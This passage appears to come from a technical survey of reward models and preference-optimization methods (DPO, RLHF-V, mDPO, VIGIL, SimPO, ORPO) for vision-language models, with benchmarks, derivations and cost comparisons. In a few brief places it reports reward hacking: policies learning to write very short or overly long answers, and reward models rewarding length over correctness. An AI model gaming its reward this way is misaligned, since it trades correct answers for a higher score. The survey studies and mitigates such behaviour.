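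Zhang and colleagues also used reward models to rank the policy's own answers, which is closer to what a reward model does in RLHF. They had LLaVA-OneVision-7B write eight answers to each question, ranked the answers with different reward models, and trained the policy on the resulting pairs with DPO. Better reward models brought only marginal improvements, far smaller than those from the human-ranked pairs. On some hard multiple-choice questions, all eight answers were wrong, so no ranking could have helped.

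This result is weaker evidence against learned rewards than it appears. The human-ranked answers came from much stronger models, so the policy may have benefited from better answers as well as better rankings.

### Learning to judge from text

Text-only preference data is much more plentiful than preference data with images. RoVRM, a 2025 reward model, used text preferences as additional training data. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo et al., 2026) extends the idea to generative reward models, which read two answers, write out their reasoning and then name the better one. Reinforcement learning can train such a model because its choice can be checked against the human label. The model earns one point for the right choice and one for following the output format.

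MSRL trains the reward model in three stages:

1. **Text only.** The model learns the format from 40,000 written explanations, then practices on 400,000 text preference pairs. The vision encoder stays frozen.
2. **Captions.** The model judges 20,000 examples in which GPT-5 captions replace the images and videos. It then learns to reproduce its own best caption-based reasoning when it sees the original image or video.
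3. **Images and videos.** It practices on 20,000 examples with the original visual inputs.

On VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 pairs that tests whether a reward model agrees with human preferences, an 8B model trained only on the multimodal pairs averaged 66.6% across three categories. MSRL, which trains in stages, averaged 75.9%. It scored 68.8% without the text stage and 72.6% without the final stage. Most of the gain came from text, although the caption stage still used preference labels from multimodal data.

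It is less clear which skills transfer, because the pattern reversed between the two model sizes. At 8B, accuracy rose by 18.2 points on general questions and only 3.7 on hallucinations, while at 4B it rose by 5.8 and 15.1. The 8B result is therefore weak evidence that models learn little from text about checking an image.

Reported accuracies for generative reward models also need checking. R1-Reward, an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning, has a published average of 71.4% on VL-RewardBench. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the released model, they measured 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. They report that the original evaluation always put the preferred answer first, so a model that favored the first answer would have scored well. The model also often got stuck repeating text, and the evaluation code then failed to find its verdict.

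### Using rules for answers that can be checked

A developer can also use a learned reward model only for answers that a program cannot check. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (Gulhane and Indurthi, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 21,192 questions. About 16,200 had answers that a program could check, including equations, numbers and multiple-choice options. A rule scored those answers, and Skywork-VL Reward, an existing 7B reward model, scored the open-ended ones.

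Before training, the policy averaged 39.3 on three mathematics benchmarks. Using the learned reward for everything raised the average to 42.3, a relative gain of 7.9%. Using the mixture raised it to 45.1, a gain of 14.8%, though this included a small reward for following the required output format. Without that reward, the mixture reached 44.4. Gulhane and Indurthi attribute the mixture's advantage to the learned model's tendency to favor wordy explanations over correct ones.

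They also replaced the 7B reward model with a text embedding model of only 22 million parameters. It converts the policy's answer and a reference answer into vectors, and the policy earns a higher reward the more similar they are. The mathematics average was 43.8, so a model about 300 times smaller preserved most of the gain, but this method needs a reference answer for every open-ended question. The evaluation focused on mathematics, multiple-choice questions, and chart and document reading, so it did not show how much open-ended answers suffer without the larger reward model.

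Rule-based rewards did not stop reward hacking. Here the policy learned to write very short, often incomplete answers, whereas in LLaVA-RLHF it had learned to write longer ones. The fix was to penalize any wrong answer shorter than the shortest correct answer to the same question. This raised the score on one mathematics benchmark from 41.9 to 44.5 but lowered it on another from 25.9 to 24.1.

### Cleaning the preference data

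More preference data does not always produce a better reward model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point to a bias in datasets such as MM-RLHF, where several models answer the same question. The preferred answers tend to come from the stronger models, so a reward model can learn to recognize those models' writing style instead of judging the answers' claims about the image.

To avoid this, the researchers had one model write all the initial answers to a given question. They gave GPT-5.2 a reference answer and had it score the model's answers twice, first side by side and then one at a time. They kept a pair only if the same answer scored higher both times, because the order of the answers often affects side-by-side scores. If every answer was good, they added noise to the image and had the model that wrote the original answers try again, which produced worse answers in the same style.

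A reward model trained on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs reached 94.7% accuracy on MM-RLHF's own test but only 51.2% on VL-RewardBench. One trained on 50,000 of the new pairs reached 77.1% on MM-RLHF's test and 75.9% on VL-RewardBench. This supports the concern about style and complicates the claim that only human annotation is good enough. However, the datasets also differ in their questions, so style may not explain the whole gap.

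For existing open datasets, the researchers used a cycle of training and cleaning:

1. Several reward models vote on each pair, and the researchers reverse the labels that the vote contradicts most strongly.
2. Their own reward model checks the labels and keeps every pair it agrees with.
3. Several VLMs judge the remaining pairs in both orders. The majority decides the label, and the researchers discard ties.
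4. They train a new reward model on the cleaned data and use it for the next round.

Cleaning the data helped substantially. Trained on the initial 470,000 pairs, the reward model judged 79.4% of test pairs correctly across three benchmarks. Adding about as many uncleaned pairs lowered its accuracy to 75.5%, while adding cleaned ones raised it to 80.5%.

### Reward models without preference labels

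*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model without any preference labels. It took captions from the web and changed one fact in each, for example turning "two brown horses beside a red fence" into "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The original caption serves as the preferred answer and the altered copy as the rejected one. A single CPU core can make 22,000 of these pairs in 10 seconds.

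The reward model is equally simple. It passes the image, prompt and answer through a frozen VLM, averages the internal vectors for the answer's tokens and multiplies the result by a trained vector $w$:

$$s_w(x,q,y) = w^\top \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t\in y} h_t$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ is the prompt, and $h_t$ is the internal vector for token $t$ of answer $y$, which has $|y|$ tokens. The 2B version has only 2,048 trainable parameters. On a 4B model, using vectors from an intermediate layer instead of the last one raised accuracy by 5.8 points, perhaps because the last layers specialize in predicting the next word.

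With a 32B VLM, this reward model scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. Training took about a thousandth of the computation of full fine-tuning. But Li and colleagues still used one labelled benchmark to choose the layer. The underlying VLM was also more accurate when it wrote out its judgments, scoring 64.6% on another benchmark, compared with 59.9% with the simple scoring method.

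The reward model could still learn shortcuts. On one set of safety questions, the 2B version scored 99.8% and the 8B version scored 18.7%. Li and colleagues traced both scores to answer length, because one version favored longer answers and the other shorter ones.

### How accurate current reward models are

The table collects published accuracies from 2025 and 2026. VL-RewardBench has two columns because some papers report the share of all pairs judged correctly and others average the accuracies for its three categories. Multimodal RewardBench has 4,711 public pairs, and MM-RLHF-RewardBench is the 170-pair test described earlier.

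| Model | VL-RewardBench (all pairs) | VL-RewardBench (category average) | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 70.2 | 67.0 | 75.3 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | – | 73.4 | – | – |
| MM-RLHF-Reward, 7B | 50.2 | 51.0 | 67.1 | 82.0 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward, 7B | 65.8 | 70.0 | 66.6 | 71.2 |
| Skywork-VL Reward, 7B | 73.1 | 69.0 | 74.4 | 65.9 |
| Label-free model, 32B | 72.4 | 64.9 | 73.3 | – |
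| MSRL, 8B | – | 75.9 | – | – |
| BaseReward, 7B | 82.2 | 80.9 | 72.8 | 91.8 |
| DT2IT-MRM, 8B | 83.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 | 89.4 |

DT2IT-MRM has the best result on the two larger tests when all pairs count equally. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that no one can reproduce BaseReward's results because its developers have not released the model or all of its data. They also say that BaseReward's category scores do not match its overall score.

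Wang and colleagues report that MSRL scores 80.5% on Multimodal RewardBench and Gemini 3 Pro scores 91.1%, but they average the scores for four groups of questions instead of counting every pair equally. DT2IT-MRM would score about 82.8% by the same method. So specialized reward models with 8 billion parameters can beat some of the best general models on one benchmark and fall well short of them on another.

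A reward model's accuracy can vary widely by task, which its overall score doesn't show. DT2IT-MRM is right on 91.3% of the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench but only 63.0% of the general ones. On coding questions in Multimodal RewardBench, it scores 52.6%, barely above chance. Results also depend on who runs the test. GPT-4o scored 74% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench in the paper that introduced the benchmark, but 58% in the later DT2IT-MRM paper.

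### Whether higher accuracy gives a better policy

The most direct evidence that reward model accuracy matters comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who used three reward models to build preference pairs, then trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on each set with DPO. LLaVA-Wilder is another conversation benchmark, and higher scores are better in every column.

| Reward model | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | LLaVA-Wilder | MMHal-Bench |
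|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 78.7 | 60.9 | 2.93 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 80.6 | 63.1 | 3.04 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 82.5 | 64.4 | 3.11 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 84.6 | 73.3 | 3.18 |

The most accurate reward model produced the best policy. But the policy produced with IXC-2.5-Reward beat the one produced with Skywork-VL Reward on all three tests, even though IXC-2.5-Reward is more than 7 points less accurate on both of the larger reward benchmarks. This may be because accuracy on the relevant kind of question matters more than overall accuracy. IXC-2.5-Reward scores 84.7% on the general questions in VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.0% for Skywork-VL Reward, and these questions resemble the conversations in two of the tests.

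Li and colleagues found a sharper conflict. They trained two reward models on different quarters of their altered captions. The models had almost the same accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, 59.7% and 60.3%, but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. They then trained a third on 3,462 pairs of correct and incorrect answers from the policies themselves, labelled by automatic checks. This one scored lowest of the three main versions on VL-RewardBench, at 61.5%, yet it was the best at choosing among a policy's captions. The captions it chose had a hallucination rate 5.1 points lower than the policy's default captions. (The same automatic check supplied the caption labels and measured the result, which may flatter it.)

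The difference arises because benchmarks mostly contain answers from other models, while a reward model in RLHF has to separate the good and bad answers of one policy. However, Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the VL-RewardBench accuracy of generative judges had a correlation above 0.9 with how well they selected answers on a test of university-level questions.

Even a useful selector may add little to training. Li and colleagues trained a policy with DPO on pairs of its own captions. Before training, 44.6% of its captions mentioned an object that was not in the image. Training on pairs ranked by the label-free reward model reduced this to 39.0%, while training on randomly ordered pairs reduced it to 41.2%. More than half of the improvement therefore did not depend on the reward model's ranking.

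### Whether a better reward model only moves the cost

All of these methods still need a source of judgments. MM-RLHF paid annotators. MSRL relied on 400,000 already-labeled text preferences and on GPT-5 for captions. DT2IT-MRM needed GPT-5.2 to score its candidate answers twice, and it trained on 64 AI accelerators. Using a generative reward model also takes a lot of compute. If it can only compare two answers at a time, ranking eight rollouts by comparing every pair takes 28 judgments, or 56 if it judges each pair in both orders.

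Supporters can answer that many of these are one-time costs. Gulhane and Indurthi downloaded Skywork-VL Reward already trained and used it for policies of two sizes. The original data cost per policy falls as a reward model is used to train more policies, and a model that scores answers in a single pass adds little generation time.

That answer depends on the reward model remaining useful for each new policy. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that a reward model works best when it is trained on that policy's own mistakes, which would mean collecting new pairs as the policy changes. This is cheap for captions, because a program can check for objects that are not in the image. For open-ended answers, where a learned reward is hardest to replace, there is usually no such program, so the developer has to get the labels from people or another model.

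## The case for training directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which MM-RLHF combined with a reward model, can also train on preference pairs alone. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the DPO loss from the same objective that PPO maximizes, which gives the method a firmer basis than most shortcuts. DPO is also much easier to run, since a developer who can do supervised fine-tuning needs little extra to use it.

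### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

For one image $I$ and prompt $x$, the reinforcement learning stage looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the reward minus the drift penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(I,x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The penalty is also an average over the policy's answers, so both terms fit inside one average. Rearranging it gives:

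$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(I,x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid I,x)}\Big] = \beta\log Z(I,x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

$$\pi^*(y\mid I,x) = \frac{1}{Z(I,x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid I,x)\, e^{\,r(I,x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(I,x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid I,x)\, e^{\,r(I,x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. To get $\pi^*$, we multiply each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and use $Z$ to rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

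Suppose the motorcycle photograph from earlier has only two possible answers. The reference model gives "the rider is a woman" a probability of 0.6 and "nobody is riding it" 0.4. The rewards are 0 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The weights are then 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09, their sum $Z$ is 1.69, and the best policy gives the two answers probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64.

With real answers this calculation is impractical, because $Z$ is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the formula for the reward:

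$$r(I,x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid I,x)} + \beta\log Z(I,x)$$

The usual model of human preferences depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair are for the same image and prompt, so they share $Z$, which cancels in the subtraction. In the example, the first term is 0.048 for "nobody is riding it" and −0.052 for the other answer. The difference is 0.1, the same as the original difference in reward.

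The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\phi$, and applies the loss that would otherwise train a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid I,x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid I,x)}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Each logarithm compares the policy's probability for an answer with the reference model's. If the log-ratios are +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one, the preferred answer is about 7.4 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62 and the loss is about 0.47. At the start of training,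 when the policy and the reference model are the same, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69.

The gradient raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight that grows the worse the policy ranks the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, about 0.38 for the pair above, and about 0.62 for a pair with a margin of −0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

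However, the DPO loss has no natural stopping point, because widening the gap between the two answers always lowers it further. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a tendency to overfit when preferences are deterministic, and a dataset with one label per pair doesn't show that people might disagree. A variant called IPO aims for a fixed gap instead, but most developers keep DPO and train for only a few passes over the data.

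Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on text-only models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO beat PPO at controlling output sentiment, and matched or improved on it in summarization and single-turn dialogue. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, but their results can differ because DPO trains offline and PPO trains online.

### What DPO removes

DPO needs no reward model, value model or rollouts. By the same accounting as for LLaVA-RLHF, a 7B policy takes 112 GB to train in full and its frozen reference model takes 14 GB. The total of 126 GB is half of what RLHF needs with four 7B models.

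With LoRA, the policy and reference model share one set of frozen weights, so the total drops to about 17.5 GB at the rank Sun and colleagues used, compared with about 50 GB for their RLHF setup.

For each pair, the policy and the reference model each process two answers, which takes four passes over the image and prompt. Generating the answers is slower, but it happens only once, when the dataset is created.

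The savings from DPO come with less control than reinforcement learning offers. Nguyen and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can combine several reward signals, while DPO accepts only preferences between answers. For example, Sun and colleagues' length penalties and bonuses for correct answers have no direct place in the DPO loss, so a developer would have to express them through the choice of pairs. Developers of large models have still used DPO. Nguyen and colleagues list Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-VL among the models fine-tuned with it, and report that Llama 4 combined it with reinforcement learning.

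### RLHF-V and its 1,400 corrections

RLHF-V showed early on that training directly on preference pairs can require little data and computation. Yu and colleagues started from the difficulty of ranking long descriptions. In their example, two answers about a clock tower give the time as 11:50 and 11:20, and both contain other mistakes. Annotators struggle to choose between such answers, and neither choice would teach the model that the clock shows 15:26.

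Annotators therefore corrected the answers instead of ranking them, rewriting only the wrong passages. The corrected text becomes $y_w$, and the original becomes $y_l$. Because the two answers share most of their wording, this removes most of the random phrasing and shallow features that the model could learn from a ranking.

The dataset has about 1,400 prompts, with answers from Muffin, the 13B VLM that the researchers wanted to improve. The answers average 64 words, with 2.65 corrected passages each. Objects account for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20%, numbers for 17% and attributes for 10%.

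Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Yu and colleagues gave the corrected tokens more weight, in a variant they call dense direct preference optimization (DDPO):

$$\log\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}) + \gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma|y_c|$$

In this formula, $x$ includes the image, $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens and $y_c$ the set of corrected ones. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 5. In a 100-token answer with 10 corrected tokens, $N$ is 90 + 5 × 10 = 140, and the corrected tokens carry 36% of the weight instead of 10%. Dividing by $N$ keeps the length of an answer from affecting its score.

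Training took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. It made seven passes over the data and processed about 9,800 pairs, counting repeats, compared with 256,000 rollouts in LLaVA-RLHF.

On Object HalBench, the share of responses with a hallucinated object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, and the share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell from 24.5% to 7.5%. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 13.6% and 7.3% on the same measures. On MHumanEval, the rate for all kinds of error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of about 26%. The paper's headline reduction of 34.8% is for object errors on this test.

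On LLaVA-Bench, which measures helpfulness, the score for conversation rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning fell from 97.7 to 91.6. Yu and colleagues describe these results as comparable to the base model's.

### Where RLHF-V's improvement came from

Yu and colleagues made two changes besides the preference training. They fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a human-labelled dataset of short-answer questions about images. They also stopped randomly cropping the training images. Random cropping is a common way to add variety, but it can remove an object that the text mentions, and training then rewards the model for describing something that is not in the image.

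Their ablation tests leave out one ingredient at a time. All the figures below are percentages of answers that people judged to contain a hallucination. The middle three columns break down the MHumanEval results by type of error.

| Version | MHumanEval | Objects | Positions | Numbers | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 68.8 |
| VQAv2 fine-tuning only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 58.3 |
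| RLHF-V with image cropping | 59.6 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 54.2 |
| RLHF-V with ordinary DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 54.2 |
| Full RLHF-V | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 52.1 |

Fine-tuning on VQAv2 alone, before the model learned from any corrections, accounts for 9.6 points of the 19.2-point improvement on MHumanEval. If that run also left out cropping, some of the 9.6 points may come from that change.

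The weighted loss contributed little. The 2-point difference between ordinary DPO and DDPO on MHumanEval, a small test, is only three answers. DDPO made fewer errors about positions but more about numbers. Restoring cropping worsened the result by six answers, although it lowered the rate of object errors. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Preference training as a whole had a clearer effect. Object errors stayed at about 34% after VQAv2 fine-tuning, and training on the corrections then reduced them to 22%. Since Object HalBench measures only object errors, preference training probably caused much of the fall from 50.5% to 12.2% on that benchmark. The ablations do not include it, though, so we can't tell how much each of the three changes contributed.

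Yu and colleagues also compared corrections with rankings by replacing their data with 2,200 human comparisons about hallucination from LLaVA-RLHF. Two hundred corrections were enough to match the resulting hallucination rate. This is better evidence for corrections than the published scores of the two finished models, which started from different base models. But a correction takes more work than a choice between two answers, so collecting a tenth as many may not reduce the cost by the same proportion.

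The corrections also had the advantage of addressing Muffin's own mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues recommend taking both answers in each pair from the SFT model, since the loss measures every change against it. When Yu and colleagues used the same corrections to train LLaVA, the hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms.

### How preference training can ignore the image

The DPO loss compares two answers to the same image but does not compare the same answer across different images. If the text alone is enough to tell which answer is better, the policy can lower the loss without using the image. For instance, if the preferred answers in a dataset tend to be more cautious, the policy can become more cautious about every image.

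*mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained Bunny, a 3B VLM, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The two versions scored similarly on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images did slightly better. Adding more pairs did not help ordinary DPO.

The experiment used one small model and one small benchmark, and even with images DPO raised the grade only from 2.11 to 2.28. The data may also have contributed to the result. The pairs came from Silkie, a dataset with answers from 12 VLMs, so they may carry the style bias that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues described for reward models. RLHF-V's pairs offer fewer shortcuts of this kind, because the wording of an answer doesn't show whether a clock reads 11:50 or 15:26.

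Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds two terms to the loss. The first keeps the answer fixed and changes the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid I_w,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid I_w,x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid I_l,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid I_l,x)}\Big)$$

$I_w$ is the original image and $I_l$ is a random crop of less than 20% of it. The text is the same for both, so the policy can lower this loss only by responding to the image. Yu and colleagues removed cropping because it breaks the match between image and text. mDPO uses cropping to create that mismatch and labels the cropped image as the wrong one.

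The second term addresses a weakness of DPO that also affects text-only models. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can decrease even when the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. At $\beta$ = 0.1, log-ratios of −3 and −8 give the same margin (0.5) and loss (0.47) as +2 and −3, although the preferred answer is now a twentieth as probable as before. mDPO therefore adds an anchor, $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid I_w,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid I_w,x)}\big)$, which rises from about 0.60 to 0.85 when the preferred answer's log-ratio falls from +2 to −3.

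The table compares ordinary DPO and mDPO on the same data. Higher is better for the MMHal-Bench grade and AMBER coverage, and lower is better for the other measures.

| Model | MMHal-Bench grade | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench responses | AMBER responses with hallucinations | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| with DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
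| with mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| with DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| with mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Ordinary DPO was unreliable. It raised LLaVA's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by 8 points while lowering it on Object HalBench. mDPO did better than ordinary DPO on every measure except coverage. After mDPO training, the share of annotated objects that Bunny mentioned in its descriptions fell by 8.2 points, so some of the reduction in hallucinations probably came from saying less.

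The image term reduced hallucination more than the anchor did. Adding only the anchor to DPO lowered Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 44.3% to 40.3%, while adding only the image term lowered it to 34.3%. The rate also depended on the choice of wrong image. It was 40.7% with a random unrelated image and 27.0% with the small crop, which suggests that an unrelated image is too easy to reject.

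For Bunny, about half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from one of the eight question categories, made up of questions that assume something false about the image. The grade for these questions was 0.83 before training, 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. Ignoring the image should hurt performance most on these questions.

The second image adds computation because the policy and the reference model must each process the preferred answer again with it, which raises the number of passes per pair from four to six.

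### Better wrong images, and no image at all

*RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the crop with a similar photograph from the training set and uses the same photograph to create the rejected answer. GPT-4o mini removes the words in a good answer that refer to objects, attributes or relationships, and a VLM fills in the gaps while looking at the similar photograph. The result is a plausible description of the wrong picture. If it means nearly the same as the original answer, the method tries the next most similar photograph.

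The researchers trained two models on this data, with and without the image term. POPE's "adversarial" questions are about objects that are not in the picture but often appear alongside those that are.

| Model | POPE, random objects | POPE, adversarial | ScienceQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 88.14 | 85.10 | 66.02 | 31.6 |
| with DPO | 88.18 | 85.23 | 66.26 | 30.9 |
| with image term | 88.65 | 85.16 | 68.10 | 32.1 |
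| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 88.83 | 86.43 | 76.02 | 47.6 |
| with DPO | 88.93 | 86.47 | 76.07 | 46.8 |
| with image term | 90.55 | 87.03 | 76.47 | 48.3 |

ScienceQA and MM-Vet test general ability. Ordinary DPO changed almost nothing, and the image term usually added a small gain, though it slightly lowered the adversarial score on LLaVA-1.5. Xing and colleagues argue that a similar photograph is a more meaningful contrast than a crop, but their main results omit mDPO, so the advantage is unproven. They also acknowledge an alignment tax (a loss of performance) on some general tasks.

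*Staying VIGILant* (Xiao, Liu et al., 2026) removes the need for a second image. Its method, VIGIL, runs the model a second time on the same input but blocks the text tokens from attending to the visual tokens in every layer. The loss has the same form as mDPO's image term, with this blocked run in place of the cropped image. It penalizes the policy when the preferred answer is just as probable without access to the image.

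A factor $\alpha$ weakens the penalty for answers that already depend on the image:

$$\alpha = 1 - \tanh\big(\big|\log\pi_\phi(y_w\mid I,x) - \log\pi_\phi(y_w\mid \text{blind},x)\big|\big)$$

A gap of 0.5 leaves 54% of the penalty in place, and a gap of 2 leaves under 4%. As written, the formula uses the absolute gap, so the penalty also shrinks when the answer is more probable without the image, which is the behavior it should discourage most.

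On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the POPE score on adversarial questions was 80.5 after SFT, 82.8 after DPO and 86.9 with VIGIL. VIGIL's gain over DPO was 4.1 points at 7B and 5.3 at 72B. On a test of locating a described object, the score rose from 45.2% after SFT to 49.5% with VIGIL, but fell to 44.8% with DPO. Nothing in the training data concerned locations, so VIGIL's improvement on this test supports the claim that the model had come to use the picture more.

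The blind state accounts for most of the improvement. Removing it lowered the POPE score on random objects from 88.5 to 85.3. That is below ordinary DPO's 86.2, even though this version kept VIGIL's harder rejected answers. Xiao and colleagues also sorted questions by how much the model's predictions changed when the image was removed. VIGIL beat DPO by 0.7 points on the questions that depended least on the image and by 9.3 on those that depended most.

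The exact sizes of the gains are somewhat uncertain. One table in the paper lists a 5.7-point gain for VIGIL over DPO on random objects, but its DPO score of 82.8 matches the adversarial score in the main table. The main table gives a gain of 2.3 points.

VIGIL needs the same two extra passes per pair as mDPO, but it can save time by training on less data. With a quarter of the preference data, it matched DA-DPO, a variant that gives more weight to difficult pairs, trained on the full set. Xiao and colleagues report that this cut training time by about 70% compared with using all the data.

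### Removing the reference model

The remaining frozen model in DPO is the reference model. Removing it cuts the passes per pair from four to two and the memory needed to train a 7B policy from 126 GB to 112 GB. By this accounting, the memory saving is always one ninth of the total, which for a 72B model is 144 GB.

*SimPO* (2024) removes it by scoring an answer with its average log-probability per token under the policy alone:

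$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\phi(y_w\mid I,x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\phi(y_l\mid I,x) - \gamma\Big)$$

Dividing by length is necessary because each extra token makes a text less probable, so a plain sum would favor short answers. In DPO, the reference model's probability for the same text partly offsets this effect. The constant $\gamma$ (unrelated to the weight in DDPO) is a target that the weighted gap between the preferred and rejected answers has to exceed. If their average log-probabilities are −0.8 and −1.2, with $\beta$ = 2 and $\gamma$ = 0.5, the weighted gap is 0.8. Subtracting the target leaves 0.3, which gives a loss of about 0.55.

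Removing the reference model also removes the explicit limit on drift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO in aggressive training, because the policy has more freedom to drift or collapse.

A developer can also save the memory more simply by computing the reference probabilities once, storing two numbers per pair and unloading the model. This works because the reference model never changes and the dataset is fixed. *SimPO* acknowledges in a footnote that DPO can match its memory use this way, although this was not standard practice at the time. With LoRA, the reference model takes no extra memory.

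*ORPO* (2024) goes further and merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning. In ordinary SFT, a bad answer that resembles the example can become more probable along with it. ORPO adds a penalty for the bad answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\Big)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, as *RainbowPO* (2024) explains. The first term is the SFT loss on the preferred answer. The second compares the odds of the two answers. If $p$ is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the second term is 0.51 before multiplying by $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.69 + 0.26 = 0.95.

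*ORPO* uses a ratio of odds because it penalizes the rejected answer more mildly than a ratio of probabilities would. A strong penalty could suppress too many tokens in a model that has not yet adapted to the task. The SFT term directly raises the preferred answer's probability, which is the purpose of the anchor in mDPO.

The table summarizes what each method keeps in memory, for 7B models and full training without LoRA.

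| Method | Models in memory | Memory | Separate SFT stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | policy, reference, reward, value | 252 GB | yes |
| DPO | policy, reference | 126 GB | yes |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | policy | 112 GB | yes |
| SimPO | policy | 112 GB | yes |
| ORPO | policy | 112 GB | no |

### How these losses perform on VLMs

SimPO and ORPO come from research on text-only models, and there is much less evidence for using them on VLMs than for using DPO. VIGIL, a peer-reviewed paper by Xiao and colleagues, compares SimPO with DPO on the same training data. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SimPO averaged 64.9 over seven benchmark scores and DPO averaged 64.6. On the 72B model, the averages were 68.6 for SimPO and 68.1 for DPO.

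Dropping the reference model therefore did not hurt SimPO's performance, at least in these runs, which made a single pass through the data. The largest difference was 1.1 points, on a visual mathematics test. On the adversarial POPE questions, the gain was 0.3 points at both sizes, far less than VIGIL's. The small gain is unsurprising because SimPO also compares two answers to the same image, so the model can still use the same shortcut.

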